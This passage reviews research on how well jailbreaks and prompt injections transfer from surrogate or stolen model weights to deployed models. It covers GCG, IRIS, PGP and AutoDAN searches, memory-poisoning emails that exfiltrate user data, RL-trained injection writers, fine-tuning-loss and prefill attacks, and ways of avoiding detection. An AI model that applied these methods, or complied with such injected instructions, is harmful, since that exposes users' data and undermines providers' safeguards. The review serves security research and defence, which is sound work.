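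An attacker can't send a soft prompt to a closed model through a text interface, because the interface doesn't accept vectors. But many deployed models also accept images.

### Why images did not transfer

In a common kind of vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with the weights can follow the gradient directly, without the token swaps that GCG needs.

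In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to find images that would make more than 40 open vision-language models answer harmful requests. With a model's own weights they always succeeded, usually within 500 steps, and a single image worked for many different requests. But when they built an image on one model and used it on others, it had essentially no effect, even if the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Images built on eight models at once worked on all eight but not on other models.

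Gupta and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, explain this by treating the image as an attack on the representation. They argue that the language model takes text as its input but receives an image as vectors whose meaning depends on that model's own connector. In their tests, text suffixes built on two vision-language models did transfer to others, with success rates from 0% to 100%, and seemed to transfer better when the models shared the same language model.

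Under this explanation, a picture counts as input when it goes into an image classifier, where attacks transfer, but as a change to the representation when it goes into a vision-language model, where they don't. Gupta and colleagues proposed the distinction after the image results were known, so those results can't confirm it. They also ran a further test in which they bypassed the connector and optimised the vectors it would have passed to the language model. These attacks transferred when inserted at the same point in other models. This supports the view that the connectors were the obstacle, but it provides little evidence about attackers who can only submit pictures.

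Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nearly identical models to find how similar two models must be before attacks begin to transfer. Four models started from identical weights and differed only in how much additional data they were trained on. An image built on one raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. They also built an image on a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later versions of the same model. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% it reached without an attack.

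A bigger change in training procedure had a larger effect on transfer. Some developers train the connector first and then train it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Attack images built on a model trained in one stage did not work at all on a model trained in two, even though both models had started from the same weights.

When the researchers built an image using eight models closely related to the target, it worked almost as well as one built using the target itself, except when the target was the two-stage model. An outsider would rarely have eight such close relatives of a closed model, so for this kind of attack, having the exact weights could raise the chance of success from almost none to almost certain.

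Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable images doesn't prove that none exist, and they mention another team that reported some transfer between open models. They tested models that were small by current standards and built the images only with gradient searches. An image containing readable instructions would be a different kind of attack, and its success would depend much less on the details of a connector.

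## How close to the deployed model must a copy be?

Attack images often failed to transfer between models whose training differed modestly, even when the models had started from the same weights. Text attacks can survive much larger differences. The size of the difference they can survive matters to anyone who steals a model, because developers keep changing the models they serve. They compress the weights to save money, train them further and eventually replace them, and after any of these changes the stolen copy no longer exactly matches the deployed model.

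### The same weights at a different precision

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes almost every weight. An attack string that barely gets past the refusal training of one version might fail on the other. A thief could face this problem after stealing a full-precision copy of a model that the developer serves in rounded form, or after rounding a stolen copy to fit it onto cheaper hardware.

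The closest measurement comes from *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025). They built attacks on eight open chat models, tested them on fine-tuned versions of those models, and ran one fine-tuned version of each at three precisions. On average, the attacks succeeded on 75.1% of requests at 16 bits, 76.3% at 8 bits and 73.5% at 4 bits. Each model's rate stayed within 6 points of its 16-bit value, and with 100 requests per model, differences that small could be chance.

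Precision therefore seems to matter very little, but the attacks came from the models' parents rather than exact replicas, and the search deliberately favoured attacks that survive changes to the weights. A GCG string pushed to the lowest possible loss on one set of weights may depend more on their exact values. Testing this would require building such strings on a model at 16 bits and trying them on the same weights at 4 bits.

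### A small added adapter

Instead of retraining a whole model, developers often leave its weights alone and train a small add-on. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a block of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow block of numbers and A a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

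Adapters trained on ordinary data hardly affected transfer. When Tan and colleagues added adapters trained on general instructions to the eight models, attacks built on the originals succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests. Each model's rate was at least as high as after retraining all its weights on the same data. Against two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with various adapters, the attacks succeeded 52% to 64% of the time.

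*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added adapters to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. Suffixes built on the original models worked well on those models but never on the adapted versions. Suffixes built on the adapted versions had some effect on some of the originals. The paper describes transfer as near zero in both directions.

However, they had trained these adapters as a defence against this kind of attack. They chose 100 rare token sequences as traps and trained each adapter to draw a search like GCG towards suffixes containing them, while keeping the model's answers to those suffixes harmless. The training also taught the model to give harmless answers without refusing, so that a search that only checks for refusal phrases would stop too early. The result is therefore not evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't designed to mislead a search.

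The scoring also undercounts successful attacks. Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains a trap, because the owner could then trace it. When they ran the attack from their transfer test directly on the adapted models, 91 attempts produced harmful answers, and they counted all 91 as failures. The paper's other totals imply about 300 attempts, so the real success rate was around 30%. Across all five attacks, counting the traced successes raises the average success rate from about 1% to about 8%, compared with 53% on the undefended models.

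This scoring rule probably doesn't explain why suffixes from the original models failed, since the researchers list those suffixes as untraceable. If so, an attacker with the adapted weights would have succeeded about 30% of the time, and one with only the original weights would never have succeeded. The adapters average about 16 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the models they protect. How much a change disrupts transfer evidently depends far more on what the developer trained it to do than on its size.

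### A fine-tune of a known model

Companies often build products by fine-tuning a published model on their own data. An attacker who knows which model a company started from can download that model, but not the fine-tuned version. Someone who stole a model before its developer fine-tuned it is in much the same position.

Tan and colleagues tested how useful the parent is. The eight parent models were released chat models that had already been through safety training, although the paper calls them "pretrained". The researchers trained each parent separately on five datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics), going through each dataset once, to produce 40 descendants. The descendants still refused nearly all plain harmful requests.

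The researchers built attacks for 100 AdvBench requests and scored the answers with HarmBench's judge model. An attack built on a parent counted as a success only if it worked on both the parent and the descendant, which is slightly stricter than counting every success on the descendant. The table gives averages over the five descendants of each parent:

| Parent | GCG on the parent | GCG on the descendant's own weights | PGP on the parent |
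|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

Having the descendant's own weights instead of the parent's added 20 to 41 points to attack success with GCG and 4 to 37 points with AutoDAN, which improves more natural-sounding prompts by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. So after even one pass of harmless training, a GCG attacker with only the parent's weights lost roughly half or more of the success that the exact weights would have given.

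Strings built on the parent usually worked better than strings built on an unrelated model, but not always. GCG strings built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna together did poorly on most of the other families' descendants, with success rates as low as 0.6%, but reached 19.0% on DeepSeek's descendants, slightly more than strings built on DeepSeek itself. An attacker with the parent's weights can also benefit from adding another model. On Llama-2-7B's own descendants, using Vicuna alongside the parent raised success from 24.4% to 40.2%.

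**Searching for attacks that survive fine-tuning.** The last column of the table shows Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), the researchers' own method. It starts by fine-tuning several copies of the parent on other data and recording which of the parent's jailbreaks also work on the copies. A simple classifier then learns to recognise these durable jailbreaks from the parent's activations. This gives a direction in the activations, much like the refusal direction, that goes with surviving fine-tuning. PGP looks for a suffix that scores well on

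score = (h′ − h) · u + λ (h′ − h) · v

averaged over several layers. Here h is the parent's activations for the plain request and h′ those for the request with the suffix. The direction u goes with successful jailbreaks on the parent, v goes with surviving fine-tuning, and λ sets how much the second counts. The target was never among the copies that supplied v.

In all eight families, PGP using the parent's weights did better than GCG using the descendant's own weights. This compares a newer search with an older one, so it doesn't show that the exact weights are worthless. AutoDAN using the descendant's own weights beat PGP in four of the eight families. To measure the gain from exact weights fairly, PGP would also have to be run on the descendants' weights.

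At least some of PGP's advantage comes from the score it uses rather than its search method. When the researchers combined that score with a gradient search like GCG's on Llama-2-7B, the attacks succeeded on 57% of requests to the descendants on average, compared with 24% for ordinary GCG.

For Llama-2-7B, the classifier used the parent's activations to predict whether an attack would work on a descendant not used to train it. Its accuracy was around 75% from about the 15th layer onward. This held even when the new descendant had been trained on mathematics and the others had not. Tan and colleagues conclude that the parent's activations contain the information about which attacks will transfer. That may be too strong, because the classifier's task was to pick out attacks that worked on both models. If the test included attacks that had failed on the parent, the classifier could do well partly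 by identifying those failures.

PGP's results also make the choice of parent look less important. Attacks built on the wrong parent often succeeded more than 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen-7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. Matching the parent usually helped, but these small open models were vulnerable to attacks found by a good search on almost any of the others.

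The researchers' proposed defence is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly reorders and rescales the parent's internal numbers without changing any of its outputs. Across four model families, fine-tuning from this disguised parent cut PGP's average success rate from 75% to 25%. The defence is supposed to work because the descendant's activations no longer line up with the public parent's. But unrelated models' activations don't line up either, and PGP attacks from the worst unrelated parent still succeeded about 37% of the time. Perhaps the rescaling changes how fine-tuning proceeds and produces a more resistant model, in which case its effect has little to do with distance from the parent.

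### A sibling of another size

Sibling models of different sizes share a developer and often much of their training data, but not weights. Strings optimised on Qwen3-4B kept 35% to 76% of their success on larger Qwen3 models. Two 2026 studies tested siblings among OpenAI's closed models. Their attackers worked only from the models' behaviour, so the results show how well attacks transfer between siblings but not what an attacker could do with one sibling's gradients.

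Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, attacked a simulated email assistant that remembers things between conversations. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant reads and stores in its memory. After 100 harmless conversations, the user mentions something sensitive, such as their income or a medical condition. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails those details to the attacker. An automated search refined the emails on GPT-5-mini, and the researchers replayed them unchanged on GPT-5:

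| How the assistant remembers | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages from past conversations | 80% | 70% |
| Keeps recent conversations in view | 60% | 35% |
| Maintains a list of notes about the user | 15% | 5% |
| Has another model extract facts (Mem0) | 85% | 0% |

With the same pair of models, retention was 88% for one memory design and 0% for another. Das and colleagues suggest that the last two designs need more precisely worded instructions, which the attacker has to tune on the actual target. That seems plausible. A system that stores raw passages keeps the attacker's wording however the model interprets it, but Mem0 keeps only a rewritten summary, so small differences in how GPT-5 handled the email could have removed the instructions.

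The smaller differences are not reliable. According to the paper, each rate comes from 60 runs, but every published rate is a multiple of 5%, as if there had been only 20 separate outcomes. The fall from 80% to 70% would then be a difference of two outcomes. The drop from 85% to 0% is far too large to be chance, but it may be only partly due to the distance between the models, since GPT-5 may also be harder to attack with this memory design. The researchers found it too expensive to run their search on GPT-5 itself, so the success rate of attacks developed directly on it is unknown.

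In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) transferred a trained attacker instead of a fixed prompt. They started with Qwen3-4B and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to teach it to write prompt injections. It got a reward each time an injection worked. Against a strong target, an untrained attacker never succeeds and so never learns anything, so the researchers trained it on GPT-5-nano first, then on GPT-5.6 Luna and finally on the more resistant GPT-5.6 Terra. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection cases for agents that shop, manage code and handle everyday tasks. The attacker wrote up to ten new injections for each case:

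| Target | Single attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (used in training) | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (used in training) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |

Sol belongs to the same family as the models in the attacker's training, yet it resisted attacks better than every model from outside that family. Yin and colleagues call it the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models, so its low attack success rate probably reflects how hard it is to attack more than how much it differs from Terra. An attacker can't assume that another model from the target's family will be a good substitute for the target.

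Practising on the actual target made a large difference. The attacker trained on Luna succeeded on only 6.1% of Terra's coding cases within ten attempts, but after further training on those same cases, it reached 58.3%. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed on all 1,800 attempts. The researchers did the training on Terra through the API, without any weights, but they couldn't afford to repeat it on Sol. A thief with Sol's weights could do so, given enough hardware to run the model.

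### A later version

Yin and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer updates a model. They trained the Terra attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2, where it succeeded 82.3% of the time within ten attempts. With no more training, it succeeded 73.9% of the time on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker trained only on OpenAI's models reached 22.0% on the new version, so training on the previous version added about 52 points.

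The change from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna disrupted the attacker more, cutting its success rate within ten attempts from 93.8% to 47.3%. The drop was much larger on shopping tasks (87.8% to 15.0%) than on coding tasks (96.1% to 80.0%). OpenAI hasn't published how the two models are related, so it is unclear whether the newer one is a retrained version of the older or a different model that shares the Luna name.

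An attacker that writes fresh injections for each case should work better against a new version of the model than a fixed string would. The trained attacker had learned to present the planted task as a required step in the user's own request, and that approach doesn't depend on particular tokens. None of these tests measured how well strings optimised on the weights of one version of a deployed model work against the next.

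### How long stolen weights stay useful

Stolen weights remain an exact replica for as long as the developer keeps serving that version, which for Claude 2 was two years.

If the developer then fine-tunes the model for ordinary purposes, the old weights become less useful but still help. Judging by the results in *One Leak Away*, GCG strings built on them would do perhaps a third to a half as well as strings built on the new weights. The thief can also fine-tune the stolen copy in several ways and look for attacks that work on all the results, as PGP does. Those 40 descendants had only light training, though, and a developer might change a model much more between releases.

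Extra safety training does not reliably stop the attacker either. When Tan and colleagues gave the descendant models another round of training on human preferences, PGP's success rate fell by 5 to 13 percentage points but stayed above 50% in every family. Three defences that retrain a model against harmful requests lowered it from 75% to between 59% and 65% on average. In these tests, the attacker did not try to adapt to the changes.

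TrapSuffix suggests that a developer who knows about a theft could do better by training the model against attacks from the old weights. Its adapters, which add a few megabytes, stopped every suffix built on the original models. But Du and colleagues designed it for optimised suffixes and say attacks in ordinary language are outside its scope, so a thief could use the stolen copy to develop readable prompts instead.

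Evidence is scarcest for cases where the developer replaces the model entirely. After Meta's update, an attacker trained on the previous version kept 90% of its success, but this was only one update, and the attacker worked without weights. Sol is harder to attack than Terra. If a replacement is harder to attack than its predecessor by the same margin, most attacks developed on the old weights will fail. The old weights would then be just another surrogate, and a recent open model might work as well.

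## How good a surrogate can an attacker get without the weights?

Most of the surrogates described so far were open models that researchers used more or less as downloaded. Attackers can improve on this, and the more they do, the less stolen weights add. Researchers have trained surrogates to imitate their targets, chosen better objectives for the attack search on a surrogate, and replaced some of what a surrogate provides with numbers from the target's own interface.

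### Imitating the target on harmless questions

The 2023 results gave some evidence that attacks transfer better from a surrogate that imitates the target, because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and attack strings made with Vicuna worked unusually well on GPT-3.5. Angell and colleagues tested this with three pairs of models from different families. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B to imitate Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B. For each pair, they trained the surrogate once on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions.

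They never sent the target a harmful request, because a real attacker might want to avoid attention. In a February talk, Angell (2026) said he knew jailbreak researchers whom AI companies had emailed to ask what they were trying to do, and that such people could be banned.

Training on harmless answers can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. If a surrogate refuses nothing, every attack appears to work on it, so it is useless for developing attacks. The researchers therefore added about 5,000 of the surrogate's own refusals to the training data.

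On the study's neighbour-based measure, similarity between Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, given that few pairs among the 20 models studied scored above 0.5. Most of the rise came early in training, so an attacker might need far fewer than 52,000 answers.

When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers of Llama 3 8B, which belongs to the same family, the similarity between the two hardly changed. Models in the same family have often learned from the same data or from one another, so there may be little left to copy. If so, an attacker who already has a model from the target's family would gain little from imitation, while one who has only an unrelated model could gain more.

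Transfer rose for all three pairs, but Angell and colleagues do not say in their text by how much. To measure transfer, they took the jailbreaks that scored above a threshold on the surrogate and averaged the target's best score in ten responses to each. This measure needs careful interpretation because training the surrogate did not change the ready-made jailbreaks in the test, only which of them passed the threshold.

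In a hypothetical set of 100 jailbreaks, 40 work on the surrogate before training, and 16 of those also work on the target, so transfer is 40%. After training, 20 work on the surrogate and 14 of those work on the target, so transfer is 70%. Success on the surrogate now better predicts success on the target, but an attacker who tries only the jailbreaks that work on the surrogate ends up with 14 working attacks instead of 16. The trained surrogate is still worth using if each failed attempt risks a ban, because 6 attempts fail instead of 24.

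Counting only the best of ten responses also raises the measured success rate. For nearly one in five of the study's jailbreak prompts, the ten responses received both the lowest and the highest possible scores.

In the more relevant test, the researchers used GCG to build new strings on each surrogate before and after training. Strings from the trained surrogates transferred better at every threshold, and the larger surrogates improved more. These results use the best saved version from each training run. If the researchers chose that version by its success on the target, a real attacker would have to send test attacks to the target to make the same choice.

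Angell and colleagues conclude that similarity causes transfer. Their experiment is better evidence for this than a correlation between existing models, but transfer and similarity didn't rise and level off together, which they attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. The 2025 version of the paper describes no control in which the same surrogate learns from an unrelated model's answers. If that raised transfer to the target just as much, the cause would be the extra training rather than similarity.

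A listener at the talk raised another objection. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after its refusal training, but only the trained version would refuse harmful ones. A surrogate could likewise come to resemble its target on harmless questions yet remain much easier to attack. Strings that work on the surrogate may then be too weak for the target.

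Copying the target's refusals as well may not fix this. Meade and colleagues found that a model trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers learned to refuse but not to resist GCG. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini and found that this made them less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

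Training on a model's harmless answers may, however, transfer more than its style. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up undesirable traits from its teacher through training data that looks innocent. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, describe the existing evidence for this as qualitative. To measure the effect, they altered two teacher models by varying amounts and trained students only on the teachers' benign answers.

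The kind of attack probably matters as well. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of Angell's study accepted at a 2026 conference, reports that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than ones that disguise the request with a cipher. The paper argues that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models have in common. If so, these attacks should benefit most from a surrogate trained to be more like the target.

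All three targets were open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues report no success rates for attacks built on the targets' own weights, so we know that imitation improves a surrogate, but not how much of the gap to an exact replica it closes. Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from trying imitation, since all the study's experiments took less than two weeks on one server with eight GPUs.

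### A better goal for the search

GCG only rewards an agreeing opening, which a string can produce without disabling whatever makes the model refuse. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, added the refusal itself to the score. Their method, IRIS, looks for a suffix that makes this quantity small:

L(x) = −(1 − β) log p(y | x) + β Σ (r · h)²

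Here x is the request with the suffix, and y is the answer the attacker wants. The refusal direction is r, h is the list of activations at the last token of the input, and the sum runs over the model's layers. β sets how much the second term counts. That term is smallest when the activations have no component along the refusal direction. The researchers set y to the answer that the surrogate gives when they remove the refusal direction from its activations, rather than to a stock opening.

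An attacker needs a model's weights for all of this, but can use the surrogate's. The finished suffix is ordinary text, a kind of attack that Gupta and colleagues expect can transfer.

Huang and colleagues built 50 suffixes, each for one request, on a single surrogate, Llama 3 8B. The change of goal raised success on the surrogate itself from 2% with ordinary GCG to 58%. Success rose from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one version of Mistral 7B. Success on Llama 2 remained low, at 8%.

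They then picked one suffix and tried it on 50 new requests to closed models. They did this with GCG and with AutoDAN, which improves natural-sounding prompts, running each with and without the new goal:

| Attack built on Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
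| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The paper's best-known results, 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 76% on GPT-4o, come from the last row. AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak and already reached 56% on GPT-4o without IRIS, so IRIS added 20 percentage points. For strings that a search produced from scratch, IRIS raised the rate from 2% to 22%.

This also explains most of the difference from the 2024 workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. Its abstract gives 86% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% for GPT-4 and 22% for GPT-4o, which are close to the rates for GCG with IRIS. The GPT-4o rate rose from 22% to 76% because the later version used a search that starts from human-written text, not because the same strings did better.

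Under 10% of the suffixes worked widely, so an attacker has to find the good ones. Huang and colleagues define the best suffix as the one that succeeds most often on the target across 50 practice requests. Finding it that way would take 2,500 harmful queries to the target. Elsewhere they imply that testing a single suffix took only one query per request, as if they had chosen it without querying the target. The paper doesn't make clear which method they used, and the difference matters to an attacker trying to stay unnoticed.

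Picking the best of many strings greatly raises the success rate even when the strings are built and tested on the same model. With Llama 2's own weights, GCG strings succeeded on 34% of the requests they were built for, but the best of the 50 strings succeeded on 88% of all the requests. Zou and colleagues had seen the same oddity on Llama 2 in 2023, when a single string for all requests beat strings tailored to each request. Huang and colleagues found that GCG's results varied greatly between random starts and that some requests reliably produced better strings than others. The search seems to stop well short of the best string, and choosing from 50 attempts makes up for some of that.

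On HarmBench, which the researchers hadn't used to build the suffixes, a single suffix succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 26% of those to GPT-4. Trying all 50 suffixes on each request raised the rates to 83% and 58%. GPT-4o's exact weights could therefore have added at most 44 percentage points for an attacker with one try and 17 for an attacker with 50. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were somewhat harder to attack. On the AdvBench requests, a single suffix succeeded 48% of the time on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini, compared with 76% on GPT-4o. With 50 suffixes, the rates were 82% on o1-preview, 78% on o3-mini and 86% on GPT-4o.

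With that many tries, the choice of goal mattered less. SCAV, an earlier attack that also uses a surrogate's activations, reached 92% on GPT-4o with 50 suffixes, compared with 86% for AutoDAN with IRIS.

In another test, a surrogate seemed to work better than the exact weights. The researchers attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Their transferred suffix succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, while GCG using the defended model's own weights had succeeded on only 2.5%.

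But the comparison isn't fair. The surrogate was the undefended Llama 3 8B, from which the defended model was made, so it was a near-replica of the target. The searches also differed. The 2.5% is for ordinary GCG, and Huang and colleagues copied it from the paper that introduced the defence. A fair test would run IRIS on the defended model's weights. A thief who has those weights can still download Llama 3 and build attacks on it, so having the defended model's weights can't leave the thief worse off.

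The result does show that a low success rate for attacks using a model's own weights can be a sign of a poor search. A developer who relied on the 2.5% would have thought the defended model much safer than it was. (The workshop abstract set a still more dramatic 96% against the same 2.5%. In the published paper, GCG with IRIS succeeds on 74% of AdvBench requests to the defended model and AutoDAN with IRIS on 46%. The 25% is for AutoDAN with IRIS too, but on a different test set and with a different judge.)

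These targets are old, and the most recent closed model among them, o3-mini, came out in early 2025. Angell said in his talk that he thought GCG strings no longer work well on most models, and ordinary GCG strings from Qwen3-4B had almost no effect on GPT-5. Neither observation tests IRIS itself, but the 76% for GPT-4o is a poor guide to how well a surrogate would work against a current model.

### What the target's own interface gives away

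Some interfaces return enough information to estimate the loss on the target itself, so the attacker can search there instead of on a surrogate.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes an attack guided by the probabilities of output tokens. The researchers added a suffix to a long hand-written prompt, then repeatedly changed a few of the suffix's tokens at random and kept each change that made an agreeing first word more likely. The attack succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4o, and the hand-written prompt alone was enough against GPT-3.5 Turbo. A request counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer its top score.

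The same method worked on open models without using their gradients. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hand-written prompt alone never succeeded. Adding the random search raised the success rate to about 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. An earlier study had reached 54% on the same model with GCG, which uses gradients. A good starting point evidently made up for the lack of gradients.

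The attack on GPT-4o succeeded on all 50 requests using only probabilities from the API, so the exact weights could not have raised the measured success rate. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%, so the weights might have added a few points. With the weights, the attacker could also have run the search without the model's owner seeing it. The search allowed up to 10,000 steps per request, and against a closed model every step is a query that the owner can see.

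Anthropic's API returned no probabilities, but it let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. The researchers wrote an opening that agreed to the request and let the model continue. The judge marked this as successful on every request for five Claude models, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though by the researchers' own check about 20% of the successes on Claude 2.1 were errors by the judge. This method needs no search and no surrogate, and it also works for anyone running a stolen copy. On a deployed model, it works only if the provider offers the feature.

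Several companies will fine-tune a closed model for a customer on their own servers and report the training loss as the job runs. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to score attacks on Google's Gemini models. The researchers submitted candidate prompt injections as training examples, each paired with the output an attacker would want, and used settings under which the training hardly changed the model. The reported loss then indicated how close each candidate came to producing that output.

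The reported loss was a noisy signal, but it was good enough to guide a search. When the researchers compared ten candidates at a time, the one with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few, though not always the best. Their injections succeeded 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the Gemini model, and transferred fairly well from one Gemini model to another. An injection counted as a success only if the model produced the attacker's output and nothing else, because Gemini sometimes warned the user that a hidden instruction was trying to override the task.

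By comparison, the strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two studies used different Gemini models and different tasks, and agents in the second study had to carry out actions with the right details, so the gap doesn't measure how much the loss information helped. But it is consistent with the idea that a rough signal from the target is more useful than a precise one from a small, unrelated model.

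OpenAI's API has a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, and two earlier attacks used it to learn probabilities that the API would otherwise have left out. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports that OpenAI stopped both attacks by changing the setting so that it no longer affects the reported probabilities. When Labunets and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, some smaller providers returned them for the whole vocabulary, and others returned none.

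Labunets and colleagues told Google about the fine-tuning attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google stopped allowing training settings that barely change the model and required at least four examples per reported loss, so that customers could no longer tell which loss belonged to which example. These changes block the attack as published, but they also give customers who fine-tune for ordinary reasons less control. Labunets and colleagues argue that this trade-off is hard to avoid because attackers use the same numbers that help developers train a model well.

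Imitation is harder to block by restricting the interface, because the attacker needs only the target's answers to harmless questions, which are what customers pay for. A provider could look for accounts that collect tens of thousands of answers, but an attacker can spread the questions over many accounts, and no single question would reveal the attacker's purpose.

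## How much do the exact weights add?

In studies that attacked the same open model both ways, text built using the model's exact weights had a success rate between 10 percentage points lower and 66 points higher than text built on surrogates. Much of that range comes from how well each search for attack text used the weights.

### Nineteen targets attacked both ways

Wertheizer and colleagues tested how well GCG suffixes transfer between models, using about 100 requests per pair. They were studying similarity between models, but their results also show how much each target's own weights added. Suffixes built on Mistral-7B succeeded on 77% of requests to Mistral-7B itself, while suffixes from the other 19 models succeeded 34.5% of the time on average. (The paper's overall figure of 36.6% includes Mistral's own suffixes.) The best surrogate, Qwen-1.5-7B, reached 47%. Mistral's weights added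 about 42 percentage points over the average surrogate and 30 over the best one.

Another table in the paper covers 19 of the models as targets. It relies on the same automated judge but gives lower rates for Mistral, with 69% from its own weights and 38% from the best surrogate, which is now Starling. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the gain is almost the same at 31 points. These are some of the other targets:

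| Target | Own weights | Best surrogate | Average surrogate | Gain over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 54% | 12% | 4% | +42 |
| Yi-6B | 67% | 28% | 14% | +39 |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 38% | 29% | +31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23% | 1% | under 1% | +22 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 77% | 73% | 44% | +4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 0 |
| NeuralChat-7B | 81% | 82% | 73% | −1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17% | 25% | 14% | −8 |
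| Baichuan2-7B | 0% | 10% | 4% | −10 |

Across all 19 targets, the exact weights added a median of 4 points over the best surrogate and 20 over the average one. An attacker who used Mistral-7B as the surrogate for every other target would have done a median of 10 points worse than one with the exact weights.

The gain from using the exact weights can be near zero either because almost every suffix works or because almost none does. Almost any suffix worked on NeuralChat, so its own weights could add little. On Llama-3-8B almost nothing worked, including suffixes built on its own weights, which may only mean that GCG makes poor use of them. The gain was largest on models like Qwen and Yi, where most suffixes built on other models failed but those built on the model's own weights worked.

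The median of 4 is probably a little low. With 100 requests per pair, a rate of 40% can easily be 5 points off in either direction, so the highest of 18 such rates is likely to be too high by chance.

An attacker who has the target's weights can still use the surrogates, so the negative gains mean only that the search on the target's own weights went badly.

### The same targets in two studies

Eddoubi and colleagues also ran GCG in every direction, on five open models. Four of their targets appear in both studies, though perhaps not in identical versions. The table puts their results next to those of the 19-target comparison:

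| Target | Own weights: Eddoubi and colleagues | Own weights: Wertheizer and colleagues | Best surrogate: Eddoubi and colleagues | Best surrogate: Wertheizer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 69% | 44% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 23% | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | 39% | 20% | 30% |

The best surrogate's success rate differs by at most 10 points between the studies, although one study chose from four surrogates and the other from 18. Success rates with the target's own weights differ by 17 to 74 points. On Vicuna, the best surrogate reached 25% in both studies, but using the model's own weights changed that by +66 points in one and −8 in the other. Differences in the quality of the searches on the targets' own weights are a more likely explanation than differences in requests and judges, which should also have affected the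 surrogates' rates.

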